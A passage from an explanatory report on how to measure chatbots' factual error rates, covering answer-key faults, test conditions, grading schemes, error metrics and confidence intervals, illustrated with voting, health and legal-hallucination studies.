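SimpleQA had a fairly strict procedure for its answer key. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of these questions to a third trainer, and the software grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. When they read those 56, they found that 15 were correct, 7 were incomplete, and 6 contradicted the source that the trainer had cited. The other 28 revealed faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 3 percent.

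The most common faults were ambiguous questions and disagreements between reputable sources. One question asked about the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

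Haas and colleagues looked for more of these faults, using the original links and several models with web search. They removed 101 questions with ambiguous or conflicting non-numerical answers and corrected others where they could. They removed another 44 because the sources gave numbers that differed from the answer key by more than 5 percent. They also found dates that were either too precise or not precise enough for the question, and reference links that didn't lead to a useful source, including one that led to an NFT.

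Their records show how much a faulty answer key lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Removing the disputed items raised it from 54.0 to 56.5 percent. Replacing single numbers with acceptable ranges then raised it to 58.4 percent without removing a question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for instance, the new key accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. Together the repairs added 4.4 points, more than many of the gaps between models that companies advertise.

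Applying the same margin to every question would be a mistake in these three fields. Registration deadlines and statute numbers have no acceptable range. A dose may have one, but a pharmacist should set it for each drug. A test of a public service often can't drop disputed questions as a benchmark can, because voters ask about rules that are before the courts. The key can mark such a rule as unsettled and require the response to include that fact. De la Fuente and colleagues partly did this by listing pending changes in their key.

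Each item in the key also needs the date somebody last checked the source and the date the answer expires. In Arizona, for example, a temporary law for the 2024 to 2026 elections gives voters five calendar days after an election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. The previous rule for federal elections gave them five business days. A key that is correct for 2026 may therefore be wrong in 2028 even if nobody passes a new law.

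When the best models all give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. The models may instead have relied on the same outdated page, as often happened in the voting study, but the tester should recheck the key first. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. If a model errs on 3 percent of questions and the key is wrong on another 3 percent, about half of the model's apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

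### Setting the conditions

The most disputed condition is whether to test the API or the chatbot. Angwin and colleagues used APIs so that their software could send one question to five models at once and show the answers together. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, not the Llama 2 model they had tested. Google also objected that its API might perform differently from its app. Anthropic was about to add a pop-up directing voters to TurboVote, a source of official information, but only in its chatbot. Angwin and colleagues replied that many apps and websites run on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it.

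Meta had a point, but "meaningless" goes too far. An API test is evidence about the model and the products that outside developers build on it, though it is weaker evidence about what people see in the company's own app. With an API, the tester can usually fix the model version, run thousands of questions and log everything. A sensible compromise is to run the full test through the API and repeat perhaps a tenth of it by hand in the chatbot. If the two sets of grades differ much, the API results cannot be used to measure the chatbot's reliability. De la Fuente and colleagues had to test Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no equivalent API, and they caution that its results are not directly comparable with those of the other five models.

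Web search should be on if the product searches by default. Turning it off tests what the model can answer without looking anything up, which is why SimpleQA Verified forbids all tools. Testing both ways shows how much of the performance depends on search. Search logs can also help explain incomplete responses. In the voting study, only about a third of the responses that cited no source were complete, probably because the model had not searched.

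The free version is the natural choice for a test about the general public, and De la Fuente and colleagues used it. They found that the cost per response ranged from 1.7 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5, and that completeness rose with cost. From this they inferred that people without subscriptions are more likely to get poor guidance. But every model they tested was a free default, so they were comparing companies. To show that paying helps, a tester would have to put the same questions to the free and paid versions of one product.

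Location affects search results, so the researchers set each query to come from the state in question. For Meta's chatbot, they used a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. Each question also needs a fresh session. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that a run of correct or incorrect answers tended to continue even within a single request. De la Fuente and colleagues used the reset command in Meta's chatbot between questions, but could not be sure that it erased everything.

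For States United, two researchers used ChatGPT without logging in and Google in a private browser window. To test whether personal history changes the answers, they also used a Google account with a record of visiting election-skeptic sites. They collected all 79 responses from that account after Google had begun replacing its summaries with links, so they could not separate the effect of the account from the effect of Google's change. Alternating between the private window and the account on the same day would have avoided this problem.

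Asking each question only once doesn't show how unstable some answers are. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes asking Copilot and Gemini each question three times in identical wording. Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some every time. A single run would have recorded some of these as answered and others as abstentions more or less by luck. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, so repetition also gives a rough measure of the model's confidence. Three to five runs per question is a reasonable minimum for a small test, but adding runs doesn't make up for having few questions.

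The published results should include the exact prompts, the dates, the model version, the search setting and the number of runs. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a lower error rate in a later test comes from a better model.

### Experts and models as graders

Experts usually do the grading, but they disagree. In Angwin and colleagues' study, teams of two to six people, most of them including an election official, voted on each response. The share of responses counted as inaccurate was 51 percent when a majority had to rate them so, and 63 percent when one vote was enough. Team members could also see which model had written each answer, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the votes. The researchers had planned anonymous voting, but team members voted aloud or by raising their hands, which makes it easier for a confident colleague to sway the rest.

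Hiding the systems' names from graders is easy and worth doing. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, three investigators scored chatbots' texts about appendicitis without knowing which system had produced them. Their reliability was between 0.72 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, though they were scoring overall quality on 16 criteria, which leaves more room for opinion than checking a date.

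Agreement statistics can mislead when nearly every answer is right. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* reports 96.9 percent agreement on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, but a kappa of −0.03. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, so a value near zero normally signals useless grading. Suppose two graders each fail one answer in 100, but not the same one. They agree on 98 answers. Two people who failed answers at random at that rate would agree on 98.02 percent of them, so kappa is

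(0.98 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01

The graders may be competent, but the sample has too few wrong answers to show it. A tester can check them better by having both grade a batch chosen to include many wrong answers.

A model can grade thousands of responses in the time an expert takes to grade a few. SimpleQA uses a prompted version of ChatGPT to compare each response with the answer key and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two of the grades. Most human panels agree less often, but this task was easy because the questions were short and each had one agreed answer.

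In their check with the third trainer, the grader had wrongly failed only 15 of 1,000 answers, but these made up more than a quarter of the 56 it had marked wrong. When errors are rare, wrongly failing even a small share of correct answers can noticeably inflate the measured error rate. To correct for this, a person can reread every answer the model grader fails, along with a random sample of those it passes.

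To find the responses that were hardest to grade, Haas and colleagues had the model grade each response ten times with the randomness turned up, then read the ones whose grades varied most. These included correct answers that added extra information and numbers that were nearly right, such as 180 stars an hour when the key had 200. The grades also varied on whether a response counted as an attempt if it said that the information did not exist, or hedged without quite refusing. Chatbots often respond in all of these ways when people ask about law or medicine, so the grading instructions need a rule for each. Under SimpleQA's rule on hedging, a claim that contradicts the key is incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure.

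De la Fuente and colleagues used a model in both of the usual ways, to assist human graders and to grade on its own. For neutral questions, the model compared each response with the key and listed possible faults, and then seven analysts assigned the grades. They later regraded 300 responses to check consistency. This saves time and leaves the judgment to people, though analysts who start from a list of suspected faults may miss one that isn't on it. For the leading questions, the model assigned the grades itself. Analysts checked only 5 percent of those 600 responses, about 30, and put the model's accuracy between 92 and 100 percent.

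### Four grading schemes

The schemes below come from studies that readers are likely to see quoted against one another.

| Study | Grades | Who assigns them | Treatment of an outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | One of four codes: accurate and complete, incomplete or hedging, outdated, inaccurate. Refusals are separate. | Seven analysts, with a model's list of possible faults | Has its own code |
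| States United | Two independent codes, one for accuracy and one for completeness | The study's researchers | Inaccurate |
| Angwin and colleagues | Four separate votes: inaccurate, incomplete, harmful, biased | Panels of two to six, by majority | Inaccurate, and possibly harmful |
| Tiller and colleagues, as summarized by BMJ Group | One of three levels: not, somewhat or highly problematic | Two experts for each health topic | Depends on whether following it could do harm |

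The percentages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's codes add up to 100, and outdated answers have their own code. But each response gets only one code, so if an answer is both outdated and incomplete, the totals leave out one of those faults. States United codes accuracy and completeness separately, so its results can show that an answer about candidates contained no false claims but left out some candidates. A single incorrect claim is enough for the whole response to fail on accuracy. States United has no separate category for outdated answers, and it could not apply the completeness code in the usual way to Google's lists of links, which contain no prose to judge.

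Angwin and colleagues' scheme has the advantage that panels judge harm directly, but its definitions overlap. A response was "inaccurate" if it was misleading or untrue and "incomplete" if an omission could mislead the reader, so a panel could reasonably apply both labels to a response that left out one exception. Teams had particular trouble deciding what counted as biased, and spent a long time on harm.

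Tiller and colleagues rate a response as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment or to harm. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes half of the responses as "inaccurate and incomplete" in its first sentence. But the rating levels combine accuracy, completeness and false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so they don't show how many responses contained a false statement.

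The failure rate can depend heavily on whether graders count inaccurate or misleading statements or only potentially harmful advice. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 responses about a wrist injury and found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of them (18.2 percent), but no potentially harmful advice in any.

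Recording the components of a grade separately and combining them afterward is safest. De la Fuente and colleagues' instructions for grading responses to leading questions work this way. The grader first decides whether the response refutes the false claim, then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response links to a reliable source, and a table turns the answers into a code. Two graders who disagree can see exactly where they differ. For ordinary factual questions, the components could be whether the response contradicts the key, whether the contradicted claim was once true, whether a required qualification is missing, whether the model abstained, and whether someone who acted on the response could be hurt.

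### A mail-ballot question from draft to grade

Suppose a tester wants to know whether chatbots' answers reflect a change in Pennsylvania's mail-ballot rules. Voters there write a date on the outer envelope, and counties used to reject ballots without one. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a missing or wrong date could not disqualify an otherwise valid ballot.

A first draft might be "What happens if I forget to date my ballot?" This fails SimpleQA's rules because it doesn't specify the state or that the ballot is being mailed. A better version is "I'm voting by mail in Pennsylvania. Will my ballot be rejected if I forget to write the date on the outer envelope?" This has one answer and neutral wording, but it also identifies the rule being tested. The tester therefore adds a broader question about what happens if a Pennsylvania voter makes a mistake on a mail ballot. De la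 Fuente and colleagues asked a similar question, and all six models gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both.

The key for the direct question, as it stood when they ran their test, would contain the following.

- Core answer: no, not for that reason alone.
- Required qualification: the ballot must be valid in other respects.
- Sources: the court's ruling and the state's current instructions to mail voters.
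- Last checked: mid-June 2026. Check again before the November election, in case of a further ruling or a new law.

The tester asks both questions in the free chatbot while logged out, with the location set to Pennsylvania and search on. The tester runs each question five times, starting a new session each time. The two responses below are invented examples of how the chatbot might answer the direct question.

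Response A: "Yes. Pennsylvania requires you to sign and date the outer envelope, and a ballot without a date will not be counted."

Response B: "Be sure to sign and date the outer envelope. If you think you made a mistake, contact your county election office."

| Scheme | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated | Incomplete or hedging |
| States United | Inaccurate, complete | Accurate, incomplete |
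| Angwin and colleagues | Inaccurate; the vote on harm could split | Incomplete |
| Tiller and colleagues, as summarized by BMJ Group | Somewhat problematic at most | Not problematic |

Response A would raise States United's error rate but would not count toward the 6 percent of answers that de la Fuente and colleagues classed as inaccurate. Response B contains nothing false but doesn't answer the question. The last row uses a health scheme outside its field, which requires some guesswork, but the reasoning is clear enough. Anyone who follows either response before mailing a ballot will date the envelope, and the vote will count. Response A harms a voter who has already mailed an undated ballot and now wrongly believes the vote is lost.

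## Calculating error rates and their uncertainty

Grading produces counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Researchers calculate several different percentages from these counts, and which of two models looks better can depend on the percentage used.

### Five measures from the same counts

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Model B gets 50 right, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 48. For simplicity, no answer is incomplete or outdated.

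| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 2% |
| Error rate among answered questions | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 25% | 3.8% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 50% | 4% |
| SimpleQA's combined score | 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + questions answered) | 66.7% | 65.8% |

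A wins on accuracy and, barely, on the combined score. B wins easily on the other three.

An election office that wants to offer a chatbot needs the error rate across all questions, which it can multiply by the number of questions to estimate how many wrong answers voters will receive. A voter who already has an answer needs the error rate among answered questions, which is 1 in 4 for A and 1 in 26 for B.

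The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Developers can use it to check whether a model responds with "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer. Because the rate excludes correct answers, it can be high on easy tests even when the model makes few errors. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

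### Putting a price on wrong answers

Accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. A tester who disagrees can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus k for a wrong answer, so that one wrong answer cancels k correct ones. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p − k(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

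p > k/(1 + k)

| k | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 − 20 = 40 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 − 180 = −120 | 50 − 18 = 32 |

Under the usual rule, k = 0, even a wild guess is worth making. At k = 9, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 120 points higher than A.

The two models tie at k = 5/9, where the threshold is about 36 percent. Anyone who would rather have no answer than one with a 40 percent chance of being right should therefore prefer B. Almost everyone probably has that preference when asking about a registration deadline or a maximum dose.

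Scoring at k = 9 is a little unfair to a model whose prompt didn't include the penalty. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the required confidence level in the prompt so that the model can adjust how often it abstains.

### AA-Omniscience

The hallucination rate in the table comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers wanted questions only an expert could answer, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

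One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County. This fits the definition of a simple factual question, but hardly anyone without a law degree would ask it, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often the public gets wrong answers about the law.

The models get no search tools or documents. They are told to give only the answer, and to say they don't know rather than answer incorrectly. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the answer key gives the heating value of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct. Partially correct answers count as failures but not as incorrect answers, so they lower the hallucination rate. Section numbers and software versions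 must match exactly, which is sensible for statutes.

The main score uses the penalty rule with k = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They suggest that a later version might cut the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50 to 33 percent.

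Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, and Grok 4 led in health. Artificial Analysis normalizes the scores within each field, so readers can use them to compare models but not to calculate the share of legal or medical questions each model got wrong. Still, the fact that different models led in the two fields supports Jackson and colleagues' advice to test a model in the field where people will use it.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public, revising faulty ones and adding new ones. Models' scores fell by an average of 2 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, each asked once.

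Scores have risen a great deal since the first version. As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The figures below for the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The sign ≈ marks numbers calculated from the published ones, using

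error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | ≈2% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | ≈65–79% | 59% | ≈12–21% | ≈45–67 |

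GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 percent means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 percent. It does not mean that 59 percent of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis ranks the model second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which puts its accuracy between about 65 and 79 percent. It therefore got between about 12 and 21 percent of all the questions wrong. The test was designed to be hard, and the model had no web search.

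A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26 percent, but its accuracy was 16 percent, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, more than it got right. The model with the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard is LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards and presumably has little factual knowledge.

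A model's hallucination rate can also vary with its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort, so a quoted rate is incomplete without the setting.

Two models with nearly equal scores can also differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Argon a score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 on the older version of the test. Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, so it answered 7.5 percent of all questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63 percent and a hallucination rate of 51 percent, so it answered about 19 percent wrong. At k = 9, Argon would score about −18 and GPT-6 Astra about −107.

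### Confidence intervals

A different set of 100 questions would have given A and B somewhat different results. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in 95 percent of repeated samples. For an error rate p measured on n independent questions, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting study, 6 percent of 900 English responses were inaccurate. The formula gives an interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 percent.

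The approximation fails when errors are rare. For model B, with 2 errors in 100, it gives a range from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, and an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 0.6 to 7.0 percent for B and 13.3 to 28.9 percent for A. These intervals do not overlap, so 100 questions are enough to show that A makes more errors than B.

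If model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50, those scores do not necessarily show that A knows more. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap in accuracy would run from about −4 to 24 points. Because they answered the same questions, the tester can learn more from the questions that only one of them got right. If A got all of B's 50 right and another 10, it is almost certainly the more accurate model. If only A got 25 questions right and only B got 15 others right, chance could fairly easily explain the gap. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a study publishes only the totals.

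### When a test finds no errors

A model that makes no errors on a test may still have an error rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score. When p is small, it is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

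A model that makes no errors on 400 questions could still have an error rate as high as about 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or 7,500 wrong answers per million questions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 questions without an error.

Many health studies are much smaller. The study of chatbots' advice on a wrist injury, for example, found nothing potentially harmful in 44 responses. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as almost 7 percent, assuming the responses were independent.

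### Repeated and related questions

Responses in a test are usually not independent. Suppose 400 correct responses came from asking 40 questions ten times each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the error rate from the rule of three is 7.5 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

Most cases fall between those extremes. To adjust for repetition, a tester can divide the number of responses by

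1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per question and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The 900 responses in the voting study came from 150 questions, each put to six models. Some rules tripped up every model, such as Pennsylvania's on undated ballots. If ρ were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 900 responses would carry as much information as 360 independent ones. The interval would widen from 4.5–7.5 percent to about 3.5–8.5 percent.

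Different questions about the same rule or the same state cause the same problem. It is often easier to have a computer draw whole groups of related questions at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much the error rate varies. These calculations don't correct for how the places were chosen. The voting study used states with new or disputed rules.

Repeating questions does help when the tester wants to compare systems on a fixed set. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares copies of the same open models hosted by different companies. When the testers increased the repeats from 10 to 25 for a set of questions about long documents, the average interval narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The extra repeats alone would have narrowed it to about ±3.0. The testers also corrected two answers in the key and updated the grader, which may explain the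 rest. Of 103 hosted copies, 24 scored statistically below the company's own reference copy, so testers who reach an open model through an API should name the host.

### Consistency from one run to the next

Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score had a standard deviation below 0.005 (presumably before multiplying by 100, so less than half a point). They took this as a reason to run the full test only once. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a steady average doesn't show whether a model gets the same questions wrong every time or different ones on each run.

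Two models with the same 5 percent error rate can fail in different ways. One might always fail the same 5 questions in 100, while the other has a 5 percent chance of failing any question on any run. If a tester asks each question ten times, the first model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, and the second only about 60 percent, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The first model's errors are easier to find and fix. A user can catch many of the second model's errors by asking again, but not the first's.

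Some newer tests directly measure how consistently models answer correctly. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model, made by a competitor, scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, each model attempted 161 tasks three times. Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 of them (64 percent) right on all three attempts, the most of any model. The models differed more in how consistently they got tasks right than in how many they got right at least once.

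Wording is another source of inconsistency. The Decision Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) includes 120 questions that appear in several equivalent forms, with the options reordered, the labels swapped or a yes-or-no question negated. A voter who asks "Is it too late to register?" should get the same information as one who asks "Can I still register?", and a tester can check this by asking both.

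### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence must be accurate for the penalty rule to correctly determine when it should answer. Suppose a model is 92 percent confident in a group of answers but only 80 percent of them are right. At k = 9 the threshold is 90 percent, so the model answers and loses an average of one point per question, since 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.

To measure calibration, a tester records the model's confidence in each answer, groups answers with similar confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For example, suppose a model is right on 48 of 60 answers (80 percent) given with 90 percent confidence, and on 24 of 40 answers (60 percent) given with 60 percent confidence. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

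A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model's confidence useful. This model got 72 of 100 answers right. If it had attached 72 percent confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the confidence would be no help in deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score addresses this by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model's actual confidence, which varies between answers, scores 0.198, slightly better than the 0.202 it would score with uniform confidence.

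The Decision Index uses a score with a similar purpose. Right answers earn between 50 and 100 points and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence in its top answer. The hallucination rate can't replace such measures, because a model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero whether or not it can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Many chatbots show no confidence figure, so a tester has to ask for one or estimate it from repeated runs.

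### The chance of at least one error

People often ask a chatbot many questions, so a low error rate per question can still leave them with a substantial chance of a wrong answer. If each of n independent questions has an error rate e, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model's error rate is 3 percent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 questions is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the error rate per question must be under about 0.26 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take nearly 1,200 questions without an error.

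Errors in the answers to one person's questions are rarely independent. Someone who asks 20 questions about voting in one county may get several wrong answers from the same outdated page, while another person gets none. When errors cluster, fewer people receive a wrong answer than the 46 percent expected if errors were independent, but those who do tend to receive more of them. With or without clustering, a service with a 3 percent error rate gives about 30,000 wrong answers per million questions.

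### Reading a headline percentage

- Find the numerator and the denominator. If the figure is a hallucination rate, multiply it by 1 minus the accuracy to get the error rate.
- Check how the graders counted abstentions, incomplete answers and outdated answers.
- Find out who chose the questions, and whether they removed the easy ones or picked places where the rules had just changed.
- Note the product, the date, the effort setting and whether web search was on. Don't compare scores from different versions of a test.
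- Count the different questions, not the responses, and work out a rough interval. If there were no errors, divide 3 by the number of questions.
- Look for the number of runs and for any estimate of mistakes in the answer key.
- Check whether there is a human baseline for the same questions.

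## Law: court cases, statutes and questions from people without lawyers

The most frequently quoted legal error rates, 58 to 88 percent, come from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models from 2023. The study is still useful because it tested the models on many kinds of question about the same pool of cases, and so showed which facts they lacked.

### Fourteen questions about a court case

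Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal lawsuits start. They wrote fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is (the legal rule that later courts take from it). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, which answered from memory. According to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers sent more than 200,000 queries to each model except GPT-4.

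GPT-4 had the lowest error rate overall. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were wrong. A dash means the researchers did not ask the question at that level.

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Which court decided it? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
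| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45 | 50 | – |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85 | 64 | 74 |
| What is one case it cites? | 83 | 96 | 93 |
| In what year was it overruled? | 73 | – | – |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 45 | – | – |
| What were the facts? | at least 46 | at least 75 | at least 71 |
| How did it reach this court? | at least 47 | at least 66 | at least 73 |
| What happened to it afterward? | at least 8 | at least 45 | at least 48 |
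| What was the core legal question? | at least 57 | at least 81 | at least 76 |
| What was the central holding? | at least 60 | at least 83 | at least 77 |

Random guessing gets "affirm or reverse" wrong half the time, so GPT-4's answers showed almost no knowledge of how these cases came out. Its perfect score on naming the Supreme Court also shows little, because the question included the case's citation to U.S. Reports, which contains only Supreme Court opinions. District court cases were harder because the model had to choose among 94 courts.

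The low error rates on whether a case exists also make the models look more reliable than they are. Every case in that test was real, and the models tended to answer yes whatever the case, as Dahl and colleagues confirmed by asking about invented ones. The exception was Llama 2, which denied that 30 percent of the real Supreme Court cases existed when asked without examples, and denied that any of them existed when the prompt began with three worked examples.

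The headline figures come from the prompts with worked examples. Dahl and colleagues report no substantial difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference was large for some questions. GPT-3.5's error rate for quotations from appeals court opinions was 0 percent with plain prompts and 100 percent with examples. The researchers did not count abstentions as errors, so the most likely explanation is that the model declined to quote anything until the examples showed it that an answer was expected. A simple average of the published error rates for the plain prompts is roughly 54 percent for GPT-4 and 75 percent for Llama 2, compared with headline figures of 58 and 88 percent.

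The choice of cases matters even more. The Supreme Court sample was spread evenly over the years from 1794 to 2015, so it included many disputes that few people other than historians would ask about. Errors were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and most common for the oldest and newest cases. They were also much less common for the most prominent tenth of cases, measured by how other opinions cite them. *Miranda* is a Warren-era case in that top tenth, so questions about it are among the easiest case-law questions.

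Error rates varied less by region than by level of court. With all four models pooled, the rates for the courts of appeals ranged from roughly 68 to 76 percent. They were among the lowest for cases from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and among the highest for cases from circuits in the middle of the country. The rate was highest for the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers because lawyers generally consider it the most influential of the appeals courts.

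When models guessed who wrote an opinion, they named a few justices too often. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 did the same for Justice John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. If the same justice keeps appearing among a model's wrong answers, those answers are probably guesses.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The best now answers 79 percent of the similarly obscure questions in AA-Omniscience correctly. Those questions cover more than law, however, so comparing this score with Dahl and colleagues' rates does not show how much models have improved.

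### Dissents that never happened

Dahl and colleagues also asked two sets of 1,000 false-premise questions. One set asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and the other asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. Stanford HAI gives the example of asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 case that established a right to same-sex marriage, when she was actually in the majority.

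| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent, Supreme Court | 69% | 34% | 99% | 0% |
| Dissent, courts of appeals | 84% | 41% | 98% | 2% |
| Overruling, Supreme Court | 53% | 82% | 100% | 3% |

Llama 2, the weakest model on ordinary questions, had an almost perfect score here, but it often rejected the premise by stating that the case or the justice did not exist, and the researchers counted that as a success. Many of those responses would have been wrong under an answer key that listed the case as real.

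GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on ordinary questions but accepted twice as many false dissents. It was also more overconfident. On the questions with an answer key, its calibration error was 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2.

### Two answers that agree and are both wrong

The last five rows of the first table are marked "at least" because Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for those questions. A database can supply a judge's name, but not a one-sentence holding for each of thousands of opinions. They instead asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness switched on, and had GPT-4 decide whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be wrong.

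The method misses any mistake that a model makes consistently. GPT-4 usually replied that a Supreme Court case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision. Many such cases go back to a lower court, but the model seldom contradicted itself, so its measured error rate was only 8 percent. (The samples were also small, with 100 cases at each level.)

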